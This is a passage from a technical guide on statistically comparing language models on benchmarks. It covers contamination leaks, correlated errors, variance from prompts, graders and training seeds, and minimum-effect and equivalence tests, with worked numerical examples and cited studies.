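A real gap does change. Suppose that a random share $s$ of the items becomes ties. The gap $g$ and the discordance rate $d$ both shrink by the factor $1-s$, while the number of items $n$ stays the same, so

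$$z' = (1-s)\,g\sqrt{\frac{n}{(1-s)\,d}} = \sqrt{1-s}\;z$$

The gap therefore shrinks faster than $z$. The table starts from a one-point gap on 20,000 items at 10% discordance. Its last column gives the p-value for a gap of the same reduced size on an uncontaminated benchmark.

| Share leaked to both | Observed gap | Discordance rate | $z$ | p-value | p-value for the same gap without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
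| 0% | 1.00 points | 10% | 4.5 | 0.000008 | 0.000008 |
| 25% | 0.75 points | 7.5% | 3.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 0.50 points | 5% | 3.2 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 75% | 0.25 points | 2.5% | 2.2 | 0.025 | 0.26 |

When half of the items have leaked, a half-point gap has a p-value of 0.0016, compared with 0.025 on a clean benchmark, so the gap looks more decisive. But the leak has weakened the evidence that A is better, because the same two models would have had a p-value of 0.000008 without it. The leaked items become ties, which contribute nothing to the test, so the evaluator has only 10,000 useful items but still divides the lead by 20,000.

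Shared contamination can thus make an important gap look trivial. Suppose that switching to A is worthwhile only if A scores at least 0.9 points higher on new questions, and that its true advantage is one point. With half the items leaked, the expected 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that A's advantage is too small to justify switching.

Models trained on the same leaked test items do not necessarily memorise them equally well. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the threshold may not apply to current systems.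 If larger models still benefit more, part of the score gap between a large and a small model trained on the same leaked items will come from memorisation.

### When leaks come in blocks

Training data usually contains whole documents, so a leak rarely affects only one test item. When Qin and colleagues gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a question from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the model answered it and then wrote out the test questions that come after it, in order. Of the next 15 questions, 14 matched the originals completely, including the options and answers. On HumanEval, the model reproduced a typo from one of the original problems.

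Items that leak in blocks can cause false positives even when neither model has an advantage on average. Suppose a benchmark has 50,000 items from 100 exam papers of 500 items each. Two equally good models each have a 3% chance of having seen any given paper, independently of each other, and having seen a paper raises a model's accuracy on its items by 30 points. Each additional paper that only one model has seen moves the score gap by 0.3 points, about twice the item-level standard error, so a test that flips single items would give a significant result about 70% of the time. If the leaks affected single items at random instead, the false-positive rate would stay at 5%.

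Flipping whole papers, as for any other cluster, restores the 5% rate in this example. It also changes the result for a one-sided leak in which A has seen three papers and B none, which gives A a 0.9-point lead. The item-level p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but with one coin toss per paper it is about 0.12. The lead comes almost entirely from three papers, and three coins land the same way a quarter of the time. In half of those cases, the small differences on the other papers leave the shuffled lead just below the observed one.

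The cluster-level test accounts for luck in which papers leaked, but it will also find a difference if A's developer is less careful about removing test questions, because A will then gain on many papers. If the entire benchmark leaked as a single file, there is only one block and nothing to compare it with.

### Why related models disagree on fewer items

Shared training data affects more than the leaked items. Models that start from the same base model, or learn from similar text, tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If both have accuracy close to $p$, and their right/wrong scores have correlation $\rho$, the discordance rate is approximately

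$$d \approx 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

At 60% accuracy, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers discordance from 24% to about 5%. The number of items needed to detect a given gap falls in the same proportion. These figures from Kotawala compare four pairs of neighbours on MMLU-Pro:

| Ranks | Gap in points | Correlation | Items only the first / only the second got right | Items needed for 80% power |
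|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 32 / 20 | 34,092 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 1,449 / 1,439 | 2,727,127 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 352 / 242 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 787 / 684 | 13,086 |

The seventh and eighth models, Homer and ultiima, have a correlation of 0.90, so about 4,600 items are enough to resolve the gap between them. At a correlation of 0.5, it would take around 22,500, nearly twice as many as MMLU-Pro has. The third and fourth models, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, are close relatives, as their names suggest, and disagree on only 52 of 12,032 questions. If they disagreed in the same proportions on a larger benchmark, about 17,000 items would make their 0.10-point gap significant.

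The permutation test remains valid when two models' answers are highly correlated, but a narrower lead is then enough for significance, so a smaller leak of benchmark questions into training data can produce a significant difference. Homer leads ultiima by 110 questions. A model with 61% accuracy could gain that many by memorising about 280 questions (2.3% of the benchmark) that its rival had not seen. The scores give no evidence that this happened, but the test cannot rule it out.

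*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, averaged across pairs. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

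A regression on the Hugging Face data linked a shared developer to about 7 points more agreement, and a shared base architecture to about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the regression controlled for these factors. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

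Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who half understands the question. The study's measure also differs from the correlation in the formula above, because under right/wrong scoring two wrong answers tie whether or not they match. The results therefore support the idea that models share sources of error, but they do not give the discordance rate for a particular pair, which an evaluator has to count directly.

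The role of ancestry is less clear in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). The researchers asked 15 open models to estimate quantities in 529 questions with numerical answers, and collected about 2.5 million responses. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this trend, different models' errors on the same question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. Similar training text could explain the correlation, but so could features of the questions. Mistakes in the answer key are probably not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys made little difference.

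### Measured effects on scores and rankings

Deliberately leaking test items into training data produces gains many times larger than the smallest gaps that large benchmarks can detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the test items from six benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points above the clean copy's 42.5%. The score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another competition set, AMC23, did not change.

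A leak to every model could raise all the scores without changing their order. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined this possibility using 47 public models and 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions, mostly deliberate leaks. They compared accuracy on the original wording of 3,691 questions from four benchmarks with accuracy on paraphrases. In the standard leak condition, models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording, after correction for the same difference in the clean base model. Models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no advantage.

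Among the public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed a one-sided advantage on both of the study's checks. The largest advantage was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on grade-school mathematics.

This is good evidence that leaks rarely turn a weak model into a leader, at least among the models tested, but much weaker evidence about small score gaps. The smallest one-sided leak effect that the study could reliably detect was between 3.4 and 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark, so it would have missed the 0.9-point effect in the earlier example. A ranking correlation can also be near 1 when several closely ranked models swap places, and those are the pairs for which an evaluator needs a significance test.

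Qin and colleagues report a much larger effect on rankings. They marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6 points, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 and 1.3.

Those losses don't measure how much the leaks helped. Marking leaked items wrong replaces a bias in ERNIE's favour with one against it, because the model might have answered many of them correctly anyway. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's adjusted score is 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The published figures imply that it correctly answered about 97% of the items with no detected leak and 99% of the leaked ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the corresponding figures are about 86% and 92%. The leaks may have helped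 more than these differences suggest, since the model may have memorised items that it did not write out.

### Rewritten and newly written questions

An evaluator who suspects a leak can reword the items and test both models again. A model that relied on the exact wording should lose more points than one that did not. However, rewording can change the difficulty. On HellaSwag, Xiao and Cheng found that even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording the deliberately misleading answer options made them harder to reject.

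Comparing two models removes much of this problem. For each item, the evaluator takes the difference between the two models' scores on the original version and subtracts the same difference on the rewritten version. Any change in difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out, and the average over items is the part of the gap that depends on the original wording. The evaluator can then use a sign-flip test to check whether that part is zero.

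The test needs about 19,000 items, each in both versions, to detect a 0.9-point leak effect with 80% power, assuming that the models disagree on 10% of items in each version and that disagreements on the two versions are unrelated. Fewer items are enough if the models tend to disagree on the same items in both wordings. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a non-significant result is only weak evidence against a leak effect of this size.

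*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compares rewriting methods by their fidelity (how well results for clean models match those on the original test) and their resistance (how little contamination changes the results). Heavy edits generally gave more resistance but less fidelity than light ones.

Paraphrases can also leak into training data. Xiao and Cheng found that when the fine-tuning data contained the paraphrased questions, comparing the paraphrases with the originals detected none of the contaminated models. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed the leak, with a difference of 33 points. New questions are therefore the stronger check, but they are a different sample of items, so part of any change in the gap will be due to chance.

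### Sequestered test sets

Test organisers can instead keep the questions secret and have developers submit their models. NIST (2026) describes a voluntary programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in a road map dated 24 July 2026. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty, and to expand the programme in four phases from a few tests to possibly hundreds.

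The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and video events, and results on them should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. The planned leaderboard lists overall scores rather than the item-level scores that a paired permutation test needs. NIST would therefore have to run the test itself or release item-level scores without the questions.

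Private companies are trying similar arrangements. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes to contamination, and keeping a test secret closes only one of them, exposure to the items themselves. A model may still have read the source documents for the questions, such as the published case reports behind a private genomics test. It may have learned the outcome of an event that a question asks it to forecast, or have trained on so many similar questions that a new one needs little reasoning. Finally, an AI agent may find the answer during the test, for example in the version history of the software it has to repair.

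Several of these routes can favour one model. If A's training data ends a year later than B's, A may know the outcomes of events that B has to predict, and a significant gap on a secret set of forecasting questions would partly reflect that difference in dates. Secret items may also leak. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even access-controlled benchmarks can enter training indirectly, through data collection, further training or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

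### Reanalysis without suspect items

Evaluators can also drop the items that one of the models may have seen and repeat the test. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies such items in benchmarks where models fix real software bugs. It prompts the model with code fragments from a repository, counts how often the model completes them exactly, and uses a binomial test to judge whether the model trained on that repository. It then checks whether the correct fix was still in the repository's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method separated contaminated from clean items well, with a false-positive rate below 10%.

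Dropping the flagged tasks lowered the medium-difficulty success rates of the ten leading submissions on two benchmarks by more than 20% of their original values. The drop was about 40% for 2023 systems but 5% for 2025 ones. Some of the drop could reflect a change in the mix of tasks, because fixes that survive in the code for years may differ from those that developers later replace. Comparing tasks at only one difficulty level reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

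For a paired comparison, the evaluator should drop an item for both models if either may have been trained on it. Equal models then remain exchangeable, as long as the rule for flagging items treats both the same way. Wrongly flagging items only reduces precision. For example, dropping half of a clean benchmark at random increases the standard error by 41%.

Missed items are more harmful because they leave a bias that becomes more significant as the benchmark grows. In the example with a 3% leak to A, a detector that finds half the leaked items leaves a false gap of about 0.46 points, which becomes significant at around 18,000 items. If it finds 90% of them, the remaining gap is 0.09 points and becomes significant at about 450,000 items.

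## Variation that more items do not remove

A leak biases the gap however many items the benchmark has, and an evaluator's choices in setting up a comparison can have a similar effect. Most benchmark results come from one prompt, one scoring rule and one trained copy of each model, but people use them to support broader claims, such as that one model is better at mathematics or that one training method beats another. A permutation test on the items estimates how much the gap would change with different questions, but not with another prompt or training run, because the data contain only one of each.

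### The variance of the gap

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a score by source. A simplified version for the gap between two models is

$$\text{Var(gap)} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}}{G} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seeds}}}{S}$$

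where $n$ is the number of items, and $P$, $G$ and $S$ are the numbers of prompts, graders and training seeds that the evaluator averages over. A training seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Adding items shrinks only the first term. The full version also has terms for combinations, such as items that are unusually sensitive to wording, and these do shrink with more items.

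Each $\sigma^2$ here is the variance of the gap between the two models' scores, not of one model's score. A prompt that raises both scores by two points leaves the gap unchanged, so only effects that differ between the models contribute to $\sigma^2$. Many published studies measure the variation in one model's score, which can be much larger.

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.8 points on 25,000 items with 10% discordance. The item-level standard error is 0.2 points, so $z$ is 4.0 and the p-value is 0.00006. If the gap also varies between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error becomes $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.54 points, $z$ falls to 1.5, and the p-value rises to 0.14.

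The table repeats this calculation for other benchmark sizes. Its last column shows how often an item-level test at the 5% threshold would find a difference between two models whose average gap across prompts is zero.

| Items | Item-level standard error | $z$, items only | $z$, items and prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 points | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 points | 2.5 | 1.4 | 29% |
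| 25,000 | 0.20 points | 4.0 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 points | 8.0 | 1.6 | 70% |

Adding items cannot raise the corrected $z$ above 1.6, but averaging over five prompts would raise it to 2.7 with the same 25,000 questions. The significant results in the last column are correct detections of a small gap under the one prompt the evaluator chose, but false detections if the claim is about the models in general.

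Messing found the same pattern in 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three AI judges scored the matches, each using five prompt wordings. With 100 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all combinations about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they narrowed around the result for a single combination.

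### Different answers to the same question

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance in the same way as Miller. Prediction noise comes from the random choices a model makes in each answer, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. If each model answers every question $r$ times, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}}{r}\right)$$

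Adding items reduces both parts, because the random choices in one answer don't affect the answers to other questions. Prediction noise differs in this way from the effect of a prompt or a training seed, which can shift many answers together. A permutation test with one answer per item already accounts for prediction noise.

Wang measured both kinds of noise by comparing every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in total. For models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score:

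$$\text{Var}[A-B] \approx \text{Var}[A] = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy. Wang explains this with a model in which both AI models have the same chance $u$ of answering a given question correctly, and $u$ varies between questions according to a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution. The chance that exactly one of them is right is $2u(1-u)$, which averages $p(1-p)$ over the questions.

The rule gives a rough standard error when nobody has published item-level scores. On MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, the gap between two models with about 60% accuracy would have a standard error of 0.45 points, so it would need to be about 0.9 points to be significant. The rule is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, so it overstates the standard error for closely related models such as Homer and ultiima, whose correlation is 0.90.

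Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, where each model answered 500 mathematics problems about 1,000 times each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more precise. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, typical models must differ by about 8 points to reach significance in a paired test with one answer per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points after averaging.

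There are exceptions, and the balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, lowering it triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4 while the total stays at 1/4, so the evaluator can no longer reduce the total by averaging several answers to each question.

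Repeated answers to one question form a cluster, so an evaluator has to average them before the shuffle. Suppose data noise makes up a fifth of the variance, and an evaluator collects ten answers per question from each model but flips each of the ten paired differences separately. The design effect is then $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 24%.

Averaging more answers to the same questions can also make a trivial gap significant. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. If each model gave its most frequent answer, both would score 100%. With one answer per question, the standard error is about 7 points. With about 184 answers per question, it falls to 0.5 points, and the one-point gap becomes significant. An even smaller gap would become significant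 with more answers.

### Prompts and scoring rules

How much the prompt matters depends on the benchmark. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models' answers to 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. They tested the score gaps between models in three ways. The first test treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent. It separated the models clearly, but supported conclusions only about those questions and prompts. The second used the average gap for each prompt as the unit, which supports conclusions about new prompts, and gave similar rankings. The third used the average gap for each subject and left much more uncertainty, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The difference between the second and third tests remained when they used only 57 prompts, to match the number of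 subjects.

This is good evidence that MMLU rankings averaged over many prompts are stable, but weaker evidence about single-prompt results, where the prompt error is ten times as large as in an average over 100 prompts.

Messing also found small prompt effects on MMLU. Four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the score on 200 questions. That share would be larger on the full benchmark, because adding questions shrinks the other variance terms. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

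For AI agents, the equivalent of the prompt is the harness, the software that supplies instructions and tools and runs the agent step by step. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six harnesses. Models' scores with particular harnesses deviated from what their overall results predicted, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these deviations are independent, they give the gap between two models in the same harness a standard deviation of about 5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the intervals overlapped for every pair after Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses.

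The scoring rule can change a model's score even when its responses stay the same. Singh ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K problems using evaluation software with two built-in rules for extracting the final number from a response. Accuracy was 0.232 under the strict rule and 0.566 under the flexible one. The strict rule rejected 617 responses, many because the model put a dollar sign before the number.

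If two models format their answers the same way, such a rule lowers both scores and may have little effect on the gap between them. But if it rejects correct answers from only one model on 0.5% of the items, it creates a half-point gap between equally good models, which will be statistically significant on a large enough benchmark.

Singh also tested the same model without its chat template, the formatting that marks the text as a conversation. This lowered accuracy by 10 points on 200 GSM8K problems but raised it by 4.5 points on 400 MMLU questions.

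### Graders

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so evaluators ask another AI model to grade the responses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a paper on software for grading with rubrics, compared research agents from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions about AI research. Two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, checked the same responses against the same list of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch then ran a paired permutation test on each grader's scores:

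| Grader | Google's lead | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 points | 2.7 to 11.7 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 points | −2.5 to 9.7 | 0.219 |

With only one grader, an evaluator's conclusion would have depended on which grader they used. However, the two p-values do not prove that the average gap differs between graders. The two estimates differ by 3.4 points, and their intervals overlap widely. A direct test would subtract one grader's paired difference from the other's on each question and check whether the average of the results is zero.

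The rankings on individual questions are clearer evidence of disagreement. The graders put three agents, including one from xAI, in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions (23%), compared with 17% expected from random rankings without ties. The graders agreed on the best agent for 57% of the questions, compared with 33% by chance.

The wording of a grader's instructions can also change the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared model rankings under reworded instructions. The models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons on SQuAD v2, a reading test, but in none on MTBench, a set of conversations. Each ranking used only 100 responses per task, so a few changed grades could have reordered closely matched models.

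On AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether responses are safe, Messing found that the choice of grader and its interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance of the overall score. Part of this variance would cancel when two models are compared, because a strict grader may mark both down, but a grader's preference for one model's style would remain. Adding items would only measure that preference more precisely.

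### Training seeds

Wang points out that a training seed can affect many questions at once, unlike the random choices in a single answer. The whole benchmark is then a single cluster for the permutation test.

Such effects can be large enough to change which of two methods scores better. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two compression methods that use sample texts to decide how to round a model's numbers to 4 bits. For each of five seeds, Singh drew a new set of 128 texts from the same collection and gave both methods the same set. Across four models tested on MMLU and GSM8K, the better method depended on the seed in five of the eight comparisons.

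The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The $z$ values are based on the average discordance rate of 18%, which gives an item-level standard error of 0.36 points.

| Seed | GPTQ's lead over AWQ | $z$ from items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 points | −4.5 |
| 1 | −2.7 points | −7.5 |
| 2 | −4.7 points | −13.2 |
| 3 | +1.8 points | +5.1 |
| 4 | −1.4 points | −3.9 |

All five gaps are highly significant, but they do not all favour the same method. An evaluator who had used only seed 3 would have declared GPTQ the winner with a p-value below one in a million. The evaluator would have been right that those two compressed models differ, but would have had poor evidence about the methods. On average, AWQ leads by 1.7 points. A t-test on the five gaps gives a p-value of 0.18, and a sign-flip test gives 0.25.

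The evidence is weaker on GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 problems. Three of the four average gaps were no larger than 1.25 item-level standard errors, so the changes of winner in those cases are unsurprising. Averaging over seeds helped, and the ranking based on the five-seed average reversed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight comparisons when Singh resampled both seeds and items. Singh cautions that five seeds are too few to describe the variation between seeds well.

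Variation between full training runs also differs by benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models using eight seeds, and their accuracy varied greatly on many benchmarks, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. Accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found fewer significant gaps than chance would produce on HellaSwag, but more on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly with different seeds, and the training variation was about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark.

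Small improvements in training methods can therefore require many runs. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting an improvement of $\delta$ with 80% power takes about

$$2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points. At that level, a five-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain takes 44 and a two-point gain takes 99. By the same formula, a half-point gain would take about 1,570, whatever the size of the benchmark.

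Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce these numbers if each seed affects both methods similarly. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three shared seeds to test an extra stage of training on artificial data. Across seeds, the effect kept the same direction in every category of practical tasks, but it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on BLiMP, a grammar test.

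### When one setup is enough, and when to repeat

Some decisions concern only one setup. A company choosing between two finished models will not retrain them, so variation between training seeds is irrelevant. If it has also fixed the prompt and the scoring rule, an item-level test is enough. Such a test is also enough for engineers checking whether faster software has changed a model's accuracy, as in the lossless reruns by Kübler and colleagues. Variation between graders usually still matters, because the company wants good answers rather than answers that one particular grader prefers.

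Claims about a training or compression method need several seeds, and claims that one model is generally better need several prompts. To test such a claim, an evaluator can repeat the comparison:

1. Choose the prompts or seeds before seeing any scores.
2. Run both models or methods on the same items with each one.
3. Average the paired differences on each item, and calculate the item-level standard error from these averages.
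4. Calculate the overall gap for each prompt or seed, and the standard deviation $s$ of these gaps.
5. Combine the two sources of error.

With $P$ prompts, the combined standard error is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{s^2}{P}}$$

This is slightly too large, because it counts the variation specific to each combination of item and prompt twice.

Suppose five prompts give gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 points. The average is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.51. With an item-level standard error of 0.2, the combined standard error is 0.30 and the ratio is 2.6. Allowing for the small number of prompts, the p-value is about 0.02. A sign-flip test on the five gaps alone could not give a p-value below 0.06, because it has the same limit as a test with five clusters.

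Choosing the prompts in advance prevents the evaluator from selecting a favourable one. If two models are equally good on average and the gap between them varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the most favourable of five prompts gives model A an average lead of 0.58 points. On 25,000 items, with a standard error of 0.2 points, that lead would be significant. Messing cites a developer that tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result.

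Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which source of variation matters most. With a limited budget, it was best to add questions first and then prompts on MMLU, and to add graders on AILuminate. Training runs are often too expensive to repeat. An evaluator with only one run of each method can still test whether one finished model scores higher than the other, but should not attribute the gap to the method.

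## Testing for a gap large enough to matter

An evaluator can use several prompts, seeds and graders and still learn only that a gap is not zero. To decide whether a lead justifies a higher price or a change of supplier, the evaluator needs to choose a margin (the smallest gap that would matter) and test the gap against that margin instead of zero.

### From a margin to a verdict

1. Fix the margin before seeing any scores.
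2. Calculate the gap and its standard error, treating whole clusters as the units if items are related.
3. Calculate the 95% confidence interval and also a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the gap.
4. Compare them with the margin. If the whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin, the gap is large enough to matter. If the whole 90% interval lies closer to zero than the margin in both directions, the gap is too small to matter. In any other case, the data do not settle the question.

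In the earlier example with 50,000 independent items, A wins 2,625 of 5,000 disagreements and leads by 0.5 points, with a p-value of 0.0004. The standard error is 0.14 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.78 points and the 90% interval from 0.27 to 0.73. A is almost certainly better, but if the margin is one point, its lead is too small to matter.

The same data would show that the lead matters if the margin were 0.2 points, but would be inconclusive if the margin were 0.5 points.

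This test needs the correct standard error as much as an ordinary test does. If the 50,000 questions came from the 50 textbooks in the earlier example, the standard error would be 0.47 points and the 90% interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.3. The evaluator could then conclude neither that A is better nor that the gap is under one point. If the true gap were one point, an evaluator who ignored the textbooks would wrongly conclude that it was smaller 31% of the time instead of 5%.

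### Minimum-effect and equivalence tests

The comparison with the 95% interval is a minimum-effect test. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is no larger than the margin $m$ in either direction, and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{|g| - m}{\text{SE}}$$

The result is significant at the 5% level if $z$ exceeds 1.96. An evaluator who decided in advance to look for a lead in only one direction can use 1.645.

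An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin in one direction or the other, and the evaluator tries to refute both possibilities with two one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST:

$$\frac{m - g}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m + g}{\text{SE}} > 1.645$$

Both tests must pass, and the larger of their two p-values is the overall p-value. With a one-point margin, the ratios in the example are 3.5 and 10.6, so the overall p-value is 0.0002. A 90% interval is enough because the true gap cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin at once, so only one of the two tests can produce a false positive, and its rate is 5%.

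The table shows how often each test gives a significant result when the true gap is 0.5 points, the margin is one point and discordance is 10%.

| Items | Gap differs from zero | Gap exceeds one point (false) | Gap is under one point (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 25,000 | 71% | under 0.001% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 94% | under 0.001% | 97% |

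Unlike the ordinary test, the minimum-effect test becomes less likely to flag this gap as items are added. Stricter thresholds only delayed a significant result, but a margin prevents one if the true gap is smaller than the margin and the standard error is correct.

The first row also shows why a non-significant result is not evidence of equivalence. On 1,000 items, the ordinary test usually finds no significant difference, but the equivalence test can't show equivalence either, because the 90% interval is more than three points wide and can't fit between −1 and +1.

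### Shuffling around the margin

The paired permutation test can also check whether A leads by more than a margin $m$. The evaluator subtracts $m$ from every paired difference and averages the results, then repeatedly flips the signs of the shifted differences at random, as before, and averages them again. The p-value is the share of averages at least as large as the observed one, again counting the observed average itself.

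With a margin of 0.2 points, the paired differences of +1, 0 and −1 become 0.998, −0.002 and −1.002. In the example, the shifted average is 0.3 points and the shuffled averages have a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives a p-value of about 0.017 in one direction, or 0.034 after doubling to allow for both directions. For an equivalence test, the evaluator subtracts the margin, shuffles, and counts the shuffled averages at least as low as the observed one. The evaluator then repeats the test with the margin added instead, and counts the shuffled averages at least as high as the observed one.

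Items on which the models agree now affect the result, because each contributes −0.002 instead of zero. The p-value for the 7–1 split of eight disagreements therefore now depends on whether the benchmark has ten items or 50,000.

The shifted test loses the exact guarantee of the original because the shifted differences in right/wrong scores are not symmetric around zero. Most items have a shifted difference of −0.002, and none has +0.002. The test is still valid in large samples. When the true gap equals the margin, the shifted differences average zero, so the variance among the shuffles matches the true variance of the gap, by the same argument as for a zero gap.

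The approximation can fail badly when two models rarely disagree. Suppose that A wins on 1% of items and B never wins, so the true gap is one point, and the evaluator tests whether the gap is below one point. A benchmark of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no disagreements. All 100 shifted differences are then −0.01, and the evaluator wrongly concludes with near certainty that the gap is below one point. A benchmark of 50,000 items would have about 500 disagreements, and the false-positive rate would be close to 5%.

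If the items are related, the evaluator first shifts each paired difference, then adds up the shifted differences within each cluster and flips the sign of each cluster's total as a unit. On a large benchmark with many clusters, the shifted test and the interval give nearly the same answer, and the interval is easier to report.

### Compressed models against a one-point margin

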